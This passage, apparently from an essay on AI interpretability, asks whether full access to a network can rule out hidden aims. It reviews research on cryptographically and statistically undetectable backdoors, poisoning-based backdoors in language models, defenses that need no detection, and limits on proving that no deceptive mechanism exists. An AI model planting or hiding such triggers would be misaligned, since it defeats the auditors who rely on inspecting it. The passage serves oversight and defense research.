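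Ruling out a hidden aim requires more care, because two explanations can agree on every tested input but differ about what happens on other inputs, and only one of them may include a hidden trigger. Either explanation is enough if both are correct for every possible input, since they then predict the same behaviour.

### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

The strongest known limit on white-box access comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last few digits of the loan amount. Even if the bank has all the weights and training data, no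 efficient program can tell whether the network has a backdoor.

The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing the procedure's random numbers, which look random but contain a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. In one version, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In another, it is related to finding a group of mutual friends hidden in an otherwise random social network.

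The proof holds only if those problems are hard, and it covers only simple networks with at most one hidden layer. One of the backdoors is also weaker than it first seemed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can manipulate that network more effectively than someone with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner change any input a lot while barely changing the output. The honest and backdoored training procedures produce any given set of weights with nearly the same probability, so no detector can do much better than guessing, whatever its computing power. The result requires a first layer of random weights that training doesn't change, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Current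 language models don't have such a first layer.

A superhuman interpreter might overcome the 2022 result by solving the lattice problem. Aaronson expects AI to produce methods that break some of the cryptography now in use, though Basu and Sabin reported in late November that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. The later result would still partly hold. An interpreter that could break the cryptography could find the dangerous inputs, but networks of this type with no planted backdoor have such inputs too, so it still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted one.

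Several defenses against a backdoor don't require detecting it. For example, the bank can supply the random numbers itself and ask for proof that the company used them. An AI that trains its own successor can also choose the random numbers, as can a human company that trains its own models, but an auditor who receives a finished network can't.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without examining the network. This requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input. To get the answer for 50, a user can pick a random number, such as 812, run the network on 862 and 812, and subtract the second output from the first. If 50 is the trigger, the network never receives it as an input. Few questions that people ask a language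 model have answers with such a pattern.

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models came from training examples, and these are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such backdoors cannot have the same cryptographic protection if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. The model has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, so anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

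Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success at installing the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, not just the weights. Someone who had seen only 2023 prompts for the models Hubinger and colleagues trained would have had no such examples.

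These results all involve a deliberate attacker. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces cryptographically protected aims, so a search for an aim that arose by accident could still succeed. But the results mean that full access and enough intelligence are not guaranteed to reveal everything in every network.

### How much of a network is enough

Neither a human nor a superhuman AI can rule out a hidden aim in a model by testing every possible prompt. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Testing a million times faster would allow a complete test of prompts only about one token longer in the same time.

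Nanda asks how researchers could know that they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the network, 99% or 99.99%. Even a small unexplained percentage may contain many features. If the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were all it had, understanding 99.9% of them would still leave 30,000 unexplained. A deceptive mechanism might fit among them, since a circuit can be as small as the one Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks, which needed only 12 parts.

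A reader who commented on Nanda's argument suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deceptive mechanism in it. They would then not have to prove that the omitted part was harmless. The reader hoped that the reduced network could still do research or supervise other AIs.

Another reader agreed in principle but thought that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it covered. Running only the understood part could also make a network much weaker. This happened to GPT-4 when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. A superhuman interpreter could make the proposal more practical by explaining more of the network, so leaving out the rest would do less damage.

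In a further reply, one writer objected that researchers may not fully understand the parts they have labelled. Suppose a feature labelled "law" has a strength of 0.7134. Researchers can infer from the label that the text is partly about law, but later neurons can respond to the exact number, which may carry other information. Many simple rules that make sense separately may also have unexpected effects together. The writer put the chance that a superintelligence could deliberately hide something in this way above 0.1%, which is too high for a 99.9% guarantee, but still thought the approach could be useful if anyone managed to carry it out.

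Nanda advises combining several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. If two checks each miss 10% of hidden aims, and they fail independently, together they miss 1%. An AI could run many more checks than people can, but checks by copies of one model would often miss the same aims.

Proofs of absence are possible when the claim is narrow. Suppose an interpreter wants to show that removing any combination of neurons from a particular group of 20 has no effect on one answer. There are about a million combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this kind of question remains manageable as long as the group is small.

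Broader claims need an argument that covers many cases at once. ARC's explanation of its ten-weight network does this for all possible lists of two numbers. Greater ability could help a lot in producing such arguments for larger networks, and AI is already very good at proofs.

But a proof needs an exact statement to prove. Hadad and colleagues had one, which was that two outputs differ by no more than a set amount. Researchers have no agreed way to state, in terms of weights and activations, that a network contains no hidden aim. A superhuman interpreter might find a good definition of a hidden aim, but the people relying on its proof would still have to judge whether that definition covers everything that worries them.
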